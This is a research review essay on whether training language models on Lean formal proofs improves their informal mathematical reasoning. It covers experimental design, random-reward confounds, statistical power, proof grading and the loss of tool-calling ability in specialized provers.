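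Current models can be much better at writing proofs in prose than in Lean. Kung and colleagues assembled 60 olympiad-style problems, half basic and half advanced, in both prose and Lean. With 128 attempts at each problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 20.0% of the basic problems and 3.3% of the advanced ones in Lean. In expert grading of prose proofs that they cite, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.2% and 17.6% with one attempt. They conclude that the model can already solve the problems and mainly struggles to write valid Lean.

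The comparison involves two different models and two kinds of marking. No whole number of problems out of 30 gives 55.2%, so the graders must have awarded partial credit, which is impossible in Lean. A score of 17.6% also doesn't suggest that the mathematics of the advanced problems was easy. Kung and colleagues have better evidence from another test, in which they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct prose proof to translate into Lean. Even with the proof, almost all of the model's attempts failed. The share that succeeded stayed at 4.6% on the basic problems and rose from 0.2% to 0.8% on the advanced ones, and pass@128 did not change on either set.

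This seems to conflict with a result in *MathCoPilot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each attempted 21 undergraduate-level problems using two methods, for 63 attempts per method. The models succeeded in 10 attempts when they worked directly from the Lean statement and in 20 when they wrote a prose proof first.

The choice of model doesn't explain the conflict, because Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both experiments. With a prose proof first, it went from four to seven of Zhang and colleagues' 21 problems. A more likely explanation is the difficulty of the translation. Roughly speaking,

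$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{right idea}) \times P(\text{working Lean} \mid \text{right idea})$$

A prose proof mainly raises the first factor, and that makes little difference if the second is close to zero. Judging by the translation test, the second factor was about 4.6% per attempt on the basic olympiad problems, but it must have been much higher on some of the undergraduate problems.

The same pattern appears within Zhang and colleagues' results. Six of the ten extra successes were on differentiation problems, where successes rose from zero to six out of nine attempts. Every attempt on integrals and on sequences and series failed with both methods. For one integral, all three models found the right argument, but their Lean files still contained `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof.

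Other explanations are possible. Zhang and colleagues' models wrote their own prose proofs, perhaps at a level of detail they could translate, whereas Kung and colleagues supplied a finished solution. The sample is also small. Each model solved two of the three differentiation problems, so the six successes may cover only two problems.

As long as most of a model's failures come from its Lean code, RL will mainly improve the code. Once the model writes Lean fluently, more of its failures come from missing ideas, and the reward can start to favour better mathematics. Self-play that starts with a strong prover is therefore more likely to improve reasoning in prose than Lean training that starts with a general model.

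But strong provers may also make poor use of prose. Yuan and colleagues found that natural-language guidance helps general models write Lean proofs but can make specialized provers worse. If Lean training had made these provers better at connecting informal ideas with formal proofs, the guidance should have helped them. But it may have hurt them only because it made the input unlike their training data.

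Zhang and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 a theorem from numerical analysis, far from the competition problems that such provers usually train on. Neither model produced valid Lean. They wrote general commentary in natural language, then repeated themselves until they reached their output limit. This is only one theorem, and Goedel-Prover-V2's failure may be related to the general abilities it lost during Lean training.

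Finding errors in prose doesn't seem to require much skill in Lean. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro flawed prose proofs of two theorems from numerical analysis, and it identified a decisive error in each proof. But it failed to formalize and prove either theorem in Lean without help.

### What reinforcement learning changes in Lean proofs

If RL on Lean teaches a model to break problems down differently, the structure of its proofs should change. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) looked for such a change in Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. It examined tactics such as `constructor`, which can split a goal into two parts, and compared how much work each part took. In the data used for SFT, 51% of proofs were balanced, 14% had most of the work in the first part, and 35% had most of it in the second. For the model's own proofs of the same statements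 after RL, the figures were 56%, 16% and 29%.

Park and colleagues had seen a similar preference in Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Small models trained with RL were more reliable with balanced solutions than with ones like A/(B − C/D), where the model has to commit to the division before working out the complicated part. In another run, they removed every puzzle with the pattern A/B + C from the training data, and the model still learned to use the pattern correctly. RL with an automatic checker can therefore teach a model to recombine steps it knows, at least in a simple puzzle.

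The evidence from Lean is weaker, and Park and colleagues call it preliminary. They didn't have the pre-RL model, so they used its training data as a substitute, and some of the shift may have happened before RL. The shift also may not mean the model decomposes problems better. If balanced proofs are easier to complete, RL will make them more common even if the model hasn't become better at choosing lemmas.

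RL may also make a prover's attempts more alike. Burton found that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL solved 42 of the 244 miniF2F problems with 32 attempts per problem, and the same number with 64. For almost half of the problems, all the attempts that Burton examined began with the same tactic. With 16 attempts per problem, the model solved 38 problems using the same prompt each time, and 55 when Burton varied the prompts, mostly by supplying different opening tactics. The average gain over three runs was about 12 problems.

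Burton attributes this narrowness to RL, mainly because the base model could not prove anything and so had no variety of proofs to lose. But the model went through SFT before RL, and Burton did not test it at that stage. In Yuan and colleagues' evaluation, the base model scored 1.25%, the SFT version 9.06% and the RL version 11.25%, so most of the ability came from SFT, and the narrowness may have too. The RL model can also get past the plateau at 42 problems, or 17%, since it solved 54.9% of miniF2F with 3,200 attempts in Dong and Ma's comparison.

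If a prover's habit of always trying the same approach carried over to prose, it would be a worse problem solver there too. However, the opening tactic is a crude measure of the approach. `have` was the most common opening tactic in Burton's data, at 37% of openings, and two proofs that begin with it can state different intermediate claims and follow different mathematical ideas.

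## How can transfer be measured?

Lean training could raise scores on natural-language problems without improving reasoning, so an experiment needs a control for each other possible cause of the increase.

### A clean experiment

Every copy of the model should start from the same checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights. That checkpoint has to write working Lean and also answer questions in English. Many models fail this requirement, since general models often can't do the first and specialized provers often can't do the second. Each copy then goes through one of five treatments, or arms:

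| Arm | Training | What a comparison with Lean self-play tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lean self-play | Proves a fixed set of Lean statements and its own inventions, with Lean's verdict as the reward | |
| Lean RL | Proves only the fixed set, with the same reward | Whether the invented statements add anything |
| Informal RL | Solves the same problems in prose and earns a reward for correct final answers | Whether Lean is a better or worse way to learn than ordinary mathematics |
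| Random reward | Writes Lean proofs of the fixed set, but a coin toss decides the reward | Whether the gain depends on Lean's verdicts at all |
| No further training | None | How much the model changed in total |

The four trained arms should use equal compute. Self-play uses part of its compute to invent statements, so it makes fewer proof attempts than Lean RL. In the random arm, the coin flip should give a reward about as often as Lean accepts a proof, so that both arms receive similar numbers of rewards.

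Afterward, every copy answers the same new problems without access to Lean. Some problems require a final answer and others a proof. Graders mark the proofs without knowing which arm of the experiment they came from. The copies also take a test in Lean, because if self-play didn't improve the model's Lean, an unchanged score on the natural-language problems is little evidence about transfer.

If the reasoning hypothesis is right, the self-play arm should beat both the untrained arm and the random arm on natural-language problems. If the Lean-skill hypothesis is right, it should beat them only in Lean. Self-play could also improve natural-language results less than informal RL does, which would mean that there is transfer but Lean is an inefficient way to teach informal mathematics.

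### Practice on the same problems

Many Lean training sets are made from problems first written in prose. Most of the problems that Bailey and colleagues used for SGS, for example, come from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of prose problems from grade school to undergraduate level. If a model spends 200 rounds on the Lean version of a competition problem and then does better on the original, it may only have learned how to solve that particular problem.

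The Lean version can also contain the answer, as in the examination problem whose Lean statement included the answer, 20. The model may then repeat that answer when asked the same question in prose.

Testing on problems written after the model's training data was collected is safer than only removing the training problems from the test, because a conjecturer like the one in SGS writes variations on those problems. Training the informal arm on the prose originals of the same problems also helps, since both arms then get similar practice. The arms still differ because the Lean statements include the answers, which is another reason to use new test problems.

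### Format, length and other data

A program that marks final answers usually looks for them in a set place, such as a LaTeX box, so a model that solves the problem but omits the box gets no credit. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for any answer that contained a filled box, correct or not. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 13.8 percentage points.

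Scores also depend on the prompt format. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen's base models did much worse on questions in the official chat template than on questions in plain text. RL with the template improved the scores, but much of the gain only recovered the performance the model already had without the template.

Lean training can cause the opposite problem. When DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B was used as the guide in SGS, only 54.7% of its outputs had the right format. Bailey and colleagues raised this to over 99% by fine-tuning it on 2,048 examples. A prover that makes such formatting errors could fail half of a prose test for reasons unrelated to mathematics, and a little fine-tuning could then look like a large gain in reasoning. One solution is to fine-tune the models in all five arms on the same small set of formatting examples, with no mathematics,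 before the test.

Answer length is a similar confound. A longer chain of thought lets a model do more reasoning, but an answer that exceeds the test's length limit counts as wrong. SGS penalizes outputs that use more than 80% of the available space, so it may change the length of a model's answers without changing its mathematical ability. Researchers can check for this by reporting answer lengths and repeating the test with several length limits.

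Finally, if a training run mixes Lean with prose, as LongCat-Flash-Prover's did, only a second run with the same prose but no Lean could show what Lean added.

### Gains without a useful reward

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several other rewards. These were its gains on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
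| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any filled answer box | 13.8 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. An experiment without a random-reward control could easily mistake such a gain for transfer from Lean. However, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards not based on the correct answer changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points on the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the model.

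Shao and colleagues link the gains to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although nothing runs the code. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, even with useless rewards.

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the rise to clipping, a feature of the RL method GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Clipping limits how much a single update can raise the probability of each word, for example to 1.2 times its old value. A word with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards may therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do.

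Wu and colleagues argue instead that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, it reproduced none. A related Qwen model, given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed a question about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power and correctly answered 7. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

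Neither explanation accounts for all the results. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of the words in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that turning it off often improved the results. They also report gains from random rewards in a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger model. They suggest that strong models benefit because fewer of their randomly rewarded answers are wrong.

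Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that idea by training two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had generated the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Answer quality can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both. Leakage can't explain all of these gains either, since the test problems were synthetic.

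In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy began at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. So a prompt that only cues a model to do maths can sometimes be enough to raise accuracy. This is a concern for Lean training because every Lean problem also provides that cue.

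The result for wrong answers is less certain than the one for the coin toss. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked the "wrong" answers from Shao and colleagues and removed 16.4% of the data, mostly because those answers were correct. After training on the rest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did no better than with a reward for putting an answer in a box, and scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct answers. The coin toss doesn't use an answer key, so their correction doesn't affect that result. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the cause as unresolved because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping.

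A Lean experiment has to show that rewards based on Lean's verdicts work better than random rewards from the same checkpoint, preferably in more than one family of models, but it doesn't have to settle the cause. The choice of checkpoint matters even when the reward is good. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% before training. After training with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

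### A ratio for transfer

A small gain in prose mathematics suggests less transfer if it follows a huge gain in Lean than if it follows a small one. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) proposes a measure that accounts for this. The paper studies whether training on prose mathematics helps with other subjects, but the same measure can compare gains in Lean with gains in prose.

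For a group of benchmarks g, they take the gain on each benchmark relative to the starting score and average the results:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}$$

Here B_g is the set of benchmarks in the group, and R_b is a model's score on benchmark b. Their Transferability Index for other reasoning tasks is

$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100$$

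A second index, calculated in the same way, covers tasks that need little reasoning. A positive index means that the other abilities improved along with mathematics.

Suppose Lean training raises a model's formal score from 40% to 60% and its informal score from 50% to 52%. The relative gains are 20/40 = 0.5 and 2/50 = 0.04, so the ratio is 0.04/0.5 = 0.08, or 8 on the scale of the index. If the formal score had instead risen from 10% to 30%, also a 20-point gain, the ratio would be 0.02. Qwen3-32B's Lean score rose from 14% to 84%, a relative gain of almost 5, so the same informal gain would have given a ratio below 0.01. A model can therefore get a low ratio just because it couldn't write Lean before training.

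Huan and colleagues applied the index to more than 20 published models. Those trained with RL generally kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained with SFT often lost some. Published models differ in many ways, so they also ran a controlled comparison on Qwen3-14B-Base with a single set of mathematics problems. The RL version earned rewards for correct answers. Two SFT versions imitated correct solutions from a larger model, one with its long chains of thought and one without. The average scores, recalculated from the individual benchmarks, were:

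| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| SFT with long thoughts | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| SFT without long thoughts | 32.2% | 44.1% | 29.0% |
| RL | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

The RL version did best in every group, but SFT without long thoughts has by far the highest index of the three for other reasoning, at 741.5. The index is so high because the model's gain in mathematics was small, which makes the denominator small, and because its score on ACPBench, a test of planning, rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. It got worse on two of the other three benchmarks in the group, and without ACPBench its index would be about −25.

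For the other two versions, the paper reports indices of 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT with long thoughts. Recalculating them from the printed scores gives about 84 for RL and 86 for SFT, which reverses the order. Without ACPBench, they fall to about 15 and roughly zero, so RL still has an advantage in reasoning, but the index is a poor way to see it. A study of Lean should report the change in points on every benchmark and use the index only as a supplement.

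The comparison of SFT with RL was also confounded, because the SFT versions learned from another model's solutions and the RL version from its own. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* concludes that this difference is the main cause. Training on a model's own outputs transferred better, whether or not it used RL. Lean self-play also trains a solver on its own proofs, so it might do less damage than SFT on proofs from elsewhere. This is an extrapolation, since Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics written in prose.

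### How many problems and runs?

If a model answers each of n problems once and its true accuracy is p, its score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The AIME tests for a given year together contain 30 problems. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a model's score is √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.09, or 9 points. A model could gain or lose two or three problems by luck, so a 3-point gain, about one problem, is little evidence that the model has improved.

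Now suppose Lean training really does raise accuracy by 3 points, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the two models answer separate random samples of problems, each needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} \approx 4{,}360$$

problems, where p is 0.5 and δ is the difference of 0.03. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. MATH-500 is far too small for this.

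Testing both models on the same problems, called pairing, greatly reduces the number of problems needed. Neither model gets a harder test, and problems that both get right or both get wrong drop out of the comparison. Suppose 6.5% of the problems are solved only by the trained model and 3.5% only by the untrained one. The net gain is still 3 points, but the models differ on only 10% of the problems, so a test of about 860 problems is enough.

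Repeated attempts reduce the part of the noise that comes from the model's own randomness. If p_i is the chance of solving problem i and the model makes k attempts at each problem, the variance of its average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{k}\right]$$

Extra attempts shrink only the second term. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems, making 16 attempts at each instead of one reduces the standard error from 9 points to about 2. If it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, more attempts don't reduce the standard error. Repeated attempts help most when combined with pairing, which removes much of the variation in difficulty.

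Results also vary by chance from one training run to another, and adding test problems doesn't reduce that variation. Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2's later checkpoint 16 times on answers written by the earlier one, with random rewards. The average gain was 4.5 points, but one run went from 13.5% to 80%, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. A researcher who did only one run would probably have concluded that the training had no effect, but could have happened to get the outlier and reported a very large gain.

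Training with random rewards may be unusually erratic, so Lean RL could need fewer runs. But if results in each arm vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, three runs per arm give a standard error of 1.6 points on the difference between arms, so a 3-point gain would still be uncertain.

### Grading prose proofs

Even final answers are hard to mark reliably. When Zhu and Kang looked at 20 answers that an automatic checker had labeled wrong, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checker didn't recognize the key's answer when it was written in a different form.

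Grading proofs requires much more judgment. A grader may overlook an error because the conclusion is true, or fill in a step that the model never justified. Graders can also disagree about how much detail a proof needs. A marking scheme written in advance helps, as does a second grader for each proof.

Errors that affect all arms equally mostly make transfer look smaller than it is. Suppose graders accept 95% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones. If training raises the share of valid proofs from 30% to 36%, the share accepted rises from 35.5% to 40.6%, so a real gain of 6 points appears as 5.1 points.

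Grading errors that depend on style are worse. Lean-trained models might write in short, numbered steps that look rigorous. If this led graders to accept 20% of invalid proofs instead of 10%, the share of proofs accepted would rise from 35.5% to 42.5% even if the number of valid proofs stayed the same. The style could also reveal which arm a proof came from, especially if the model slips into Lean code. Having another model rewrite every proof in a uniform style would hide the source, but the rewrite might repair mistakes, as translations into Lean sometimes do.

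Human grading is also slow. Even with one training run per arm and one grader per proof, five arms with 860 proofs each make 4,300 proofs, which would take more than 1,000 hours to grade at 15 minutes each. Language models can grade much faster, but they have biases of their own. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B nearly always chose whichever Lean proof came first.

Researchers can measure such biases by having experts mark a random sample from every arm and comparing their marks with the grading model's. They need to do this separately for each arm, because an error rate averaged across arms would hide leniency towards only the Lean-trained model.

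## What happens to other abilities when a model is trained almost only on Lean?

Lean self-play usually starts from a specialized prover, and training a general model to be a prover can remove abilities it had before. The best-documented loss is in a non-mathematical ability, making tool calls, which are the structured messages a model writes to run a search or look something up in a database.

### How Goedel-Prover-V2 lost its tool calls

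Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained from Qwen3-32B, a general model. Chung and colleagues compared the two on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which gives a model a user's request and descriptions of some functions, such as one that returns the weather in a city. The model has to name the right function and fill in the right values. On the "non-live" half of the benchmark, Qwen3-32B scored 89.4%. It scored 4.6% after the SFT that turned it into a prover, and 18.1% after RL on Lean. The "live" half shows the same pattern.

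To repair the damage, Chung and colleagues needed examples of a model searching Mathlib and then proving a theorem with what it found. Neither model could write these alone, because Qwen3-32B wrote poor Lean and the prover ignored the search tool. So they let Qwen3-32B do the searching and had the prover write the final proof. They kept only the examples in which the proof compiled and used a theorem from the search, which left 18,000. Then they fine-tuned the prover on 100, 1,000 or all of them:

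| Model | Correct calls (non-live) | Declines when no function fits | Basic multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.4% | 80.0% | 63.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 after SFT | 4.6% | 95.8% | 0% |
| … plus 100 examples | 83.8% | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| … plus 1,000 examples | 83.5% | 36.3% | 27.5% |
| … plus 18,000 examples | 80.2% | 49.2% | 9.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 after SFT and RL | 18.1% | 91.3% | 0% |
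| … plus 100 examples | 85.8% | 21.7% | 19.0% |

With only 100 examples, all about searching Mathlib, the model could again call functions for weather services and file systems almost as well as Qwen3-32B. The same examples helped the SFT version on ProofNet but lowered pass@32 on miniF2F, from 84.0% to 82.0% for the SFT version and from 87.7% to 83.2% for the RL version.

The recovery was incomplete in the other two columns. Some test questions offer only functions that don't fit the request, and the right response is to call none of them. The damaged prover did this 95.8% of the time, but only because it hardly ever called anything. After the repair, it correctly made no call in 21.7% of cases, compared with 80% for Qwen3-32B. Chung and colleagues think it learned to call a function whenever one was available, since every repair example contains a call. On multi-turn tasks, its score stayed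 below half of Qwen3-32B's.

### Suppressed or erased?

Chung and colleagues conclude that Lean training suppressed the ability to call tools without erasing it. They found that recovery did not grow steadily with the number of examples, that it extended beyond the format of those examples, and that the damaged model still showed some awareness of tools. If the ability had been erased, they argue, each result should have been the opposite, though the three findings are not equally convincing.

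Recovery leveled off at 100 examples, but that run repeated each example 128 times, while the run with 18,000 examples used each one only once. The amount of training was therefore similar, at 12,800 examples counting repeats in one run and 18,000 in the other. The result shows that the model didn't need many different examples to recover, which is less surprising than recovering after very little training.

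The change of format was also smaller than it sounds. Chung and colleagues contrast the XML-style calls in their examples with the JSON calls in the benchmark (XML and JSON are two common formats for structured data), but the call they print is a JSON object inside a pair of XML tags. The variety of functions is better evidence, because accuracy on requests that need several calls at once rose from 3.5% to 86.5% after examples that involved a single search function.

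For the third finding, they blended the weights of the SFT version with those of Qwen3-32B in steps of 10%. As Qwen3-32B's share grew, the blends began to mention tools well before they could call them correctly. No blend was good at both tasks, because Lean scores fell as tool calling recovered.

Suppression is still the more likely explanation, but a control is missing. The same 100 examples could be used to train a model of similar size that had never learned to call tools. If that model also reached 80%, the examples would be teaching the skill from scratch. Qwen3-32B also wrote the tool-use part of every example, so the repair trained the prover on the behavior of the model it was built from. That may be why so few examples were enough, and the method may not work as well for abilities that are harder to demonstrate.

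### Trouble with instructions

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had a related problem in SGS, where it struggled to follow required formats. As conjecturer, it did no better than as guide, and only 51.5% of its statements were in the required format at the start. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the prover's RL on Lean, but they didn't test a version from before that RL, so earlier training could also be the cause.

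RL during self-play raised the conjecturer's share of usable outputs without any special examples. The guide doesn't train during self-play, so its errors would have persisted without separate fine-tuning. As with the tool calls, a small amount of training fixed a large failure.

Training in other specialties can have this effect too. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) studied forgetting across almost 30 combinations of model and further training. Models specialized in code or mathematics followed instructions less well. For example, a coding model asked who was president of the United States might add code after its response, sometimes with the answer inside the code. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Harmon and colleagues therefore caution that a model that answers a question wrongly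 after training may still know the answer but no longer give it when asked that way.

Chung and colleagues tested Goedel-Prover-V2 on calling tools and following formats, but not on informal mathematics. The model writes a long chain of thought before each Lean proof, so it practised mathematical prose throughout its training but never tool calls. Its informal mathematics may therefore have held up far better than its tool calling.

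### Informal scores before and after

At least one study has tested this directly with a different prover. In *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) compared Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B with the model it started from, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They found that, with suitable prompting, the prover would still answer in prose instead of Lean. These are the scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the 2024 AIME:

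| Test | Before Lean training | After Lean training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, pass@1 | 83.6% | 78.7% |
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| AIME 2024, pass@4 | 33.3% | 24.1% |
| AIME 2024, pass@8 | 43.3% | 32.0% |
| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 46.7% | 40.9% |

The prover did worse on every measure, so transfer here was negative, but the losses were modest and much smaller than the collapse in tool calls. The four AIME rows come from the same 30 problems, and the drop at pass@1 amounts to fewer than two problems. The MATH result is stronger evidence, because even on a 500-problem version of the test, a drop of 4.9 points would be about twice its standard error.

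Liang and colleagues blame RL that rewards only working Lean. In their view, it teaches a model to break a goal into trivial pieces that tactics such as `ring` and `omega` can finish, and to give up on deeper planning. They illustrate this with a problem from the 2019 IMO, which asks for every function f on the integers such that

$$f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a+b))$$

for all integers a and b. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, planned a route through useful intermediate claims. Setting a = 0 gives f(f(b)) = 2f(b) + f(0), and setting b = 0 then gives f(2a) = 2f(a) − f(0). Substituting both back into the equation yields f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b) − f(0), which means that f is a straight line. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B instead plugged long lists of values into the equation and handed the results to a tactic. In one attempt it simply asserted that f(x) = 2x + f(0).

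The contrast is striking, but it doesn't show that RL caused it. Liang and colleagues print three attempts by the prover but none by the same model before its RL. The Kimina comparison doesn't isolate RL either, since the word "Distill" in the prover's name suggests that it was trained with SFT to imitate a larger prover. The scores show the combined effect of its Lean training, but not which stage was responsible.

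Yuan and colleagues report the only informal scores that separate the training stages, and these are for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. They turned some MathAdv proof problems into questions with a final answer, such as computing the expected time until a random walk reaches either of two barriers. They also wrote multiple-choice questions asking which theorem or technique would be most useful for a problem.

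| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Final answers | Choice of technique |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.9% | 53.1% |
| After SFT | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| After SFT and RL | 37.0% | 33.9% |
| The same model with tree search | 42.0% | 38.7% |

The first column is the best evidence so far that Lean training can improve informal mathematics, since the share of correct answers rose at each stage. But the percentages match a test of only 81 questions, on which the model went from 21 correct answers to 30. RL accounts for four of the nine extra answers. Tree search added another four without changing the model's weights, so a gain of four answers can appear even when the model has learned nothing. The base model also had no SFT to teach it to respond to requests, so the first step may have improved its ability to answer questions without improving its mathematics.

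A net gain can also hide losses. A model that goes from 21 solved problems to 30 could have gained nine and lost none, or gained 15 and lost six. Harmon and colleagues recommend reporting gains and losses separately, because learning to solve one problem doesn't make up for forgetting another.

The second column shows a much larger change, in the opposite direction. Some correct multiple-choice answers are lucky guesses, and Harmon and colleagues give a correction for this. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, accuracy a on questions with k options corresponds to real knowledge of

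$$a_{\text{true}} = \frac{k\,a - 1}{k - 1}$$

Yuan and colleagues' example question has five options. If the other questions do too, correcting for guessing implies that the base model could answer about 41% of them without guessing, and the SFT version about 16%. This result counts against the reasoning hypothesis, under which Lean training should teach a model to choose a technique, among other skills. The drop could also be a failure to follow instructions, with the SFT model writing a proof or a calculation when the test required a letter. In that case, the 16% would understate how many questions it could answer.

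Two Goedel provers from early 2025 did even worse, scoring 4.9% on final answers and about 20% on multiple choice, the score expected from guessing among five options. One of them, Goedel-Prover-SFT, writes only Lean code, so questions in English are very different from the tasks it was trained on. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it is better at searching for Lean proofs than at answering mathematical questions.

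*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-0324, a general model, solved eight of 15 AIME problems in natural language. The paper's prover attempted the same problems only in Lean, where the statement includes the answer, so these results don't show how Lean training affected its reasoning in natural language.

None of these studies had people grade prose proofs written by a prover and by the model it was trained from, and I found no other published study that did. The evidence on informal mathematics therefore covers only final answers and multiple-choice questions. It doesn't directly measure the ability to write prose proofs, which is closer to what a prover practises.

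### Transfer from one part of Lean to another

Lean training carries over more readily when the new task is also in Lean. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) took BFS-Prover-V2-7B, a prover trained mainly on olympiad problems, and taught it undergraduate optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of a function. On the paper's own set of 400 optimization problems, pass@32 rose from 32.0% to 55.3%. On ProofNet, the number of problems solved rose from 21 to 31 at pass@1 and from 42 to 49 at pass@32. Scores on miniF2F stayed about the same.

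Li and colleagues take the ProofNet result as a sign that reasoning learned from optimization generalizes to other undergraduate subjects. But the result may be due as much to the rest of the training data, which included theorems from all over Mathlib, a real analysis textbook, and nearly 7,000 problems concentrated on analysis and linear algebra, both of which ProofNet covers. The prover had already trained on much of the test's subject matter, in the same language.

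Their first attempt shows how easily further training can go wrong even within Lean. They fine-tuned the prover on machine-formalized textbook proofs, and it got worse at optimization problems. Li and colleagues think that it had picked up the textbooks' style of proof, which led it to suggest steps that were valid but got nowhere. They give an example of such a step for this inequality, where every uᵢ and vᵢ is positive:

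$$\sum_i \left(u_i \log\frac{u_i}{v_i} - u_i + v_i\right) \ge 0$$

Lean allows the model to split off the sum of the vᵢ, which looks like progress because that sum is obviously positive. But the remaining part can be negative, which makes the proof impossible to finish. For instance, if uᵢ = vᵢ = 1, each remaining term is −1.

The successful version of the prover learned mainly from its own proofs, through expert iteration. Li and colleagues then trained it to prefer steps that had led to a finished proof over valid steps that had not.

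### SFT, RL or narrow data

Where researchers tested the stages separately, most of the damage appeared during SFT. Goedel-Prover-V2 nearly stopped making tool calls after SFT, and RL on Lean restored a few. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 lost 21 points on choosing a technique in SFT and regained about one point in RL. This fits Huan and colleagues' finding that RL usually preserves other abilities better than SFT does.

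However, SFT came first in both cases, so RL had few other abilities left to damage. A fair comparison would have to apply each method to the same general model. RL on Lean can also weaken a newly learned habit. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) taught provers to reflect on their own attempts and found that this tendency weakened during RL.

OptProver suggests that SFT isn't harmful in itself. Training on textbook proofs hurt the model, while training on proofs it had found itself helped, though the second run also had more data and more varied statements. The proofs a model imitates may matter more than whether it is trained with SFT or RL.

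The narrow training data is probably also a cause. Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting in general, coding and mathematical models, and the results for SFT and RL were so similar that they did not report them separately. Goedel-Prover-V2's near-total collapse is unusual by comparison, and so is its training on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. However, Harmon and colleagues mostly measured knowledge and reasoning, and the ability to make tool calls may be easier to lose. Neither team repeated Goedel-Prover-V2's SFT with general data mixed in, which would settle whether the narrow data contributed.

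### Starting self-play from a damaged prover

If a prover has already lost some informal ability, the measured effect of self-play depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Suppose a general model scores 80% on prose problems, the prover made from it scores 75%, and the same prover after self-play scores 78%. Self-play has raised the score by 3 points, but the Lean training as a whole has lowered it by 2. The 3-point gain is the relevant figure for whether self-play transfers, and the 2-point loss is the one for deciding whether to train a general model on Lean.

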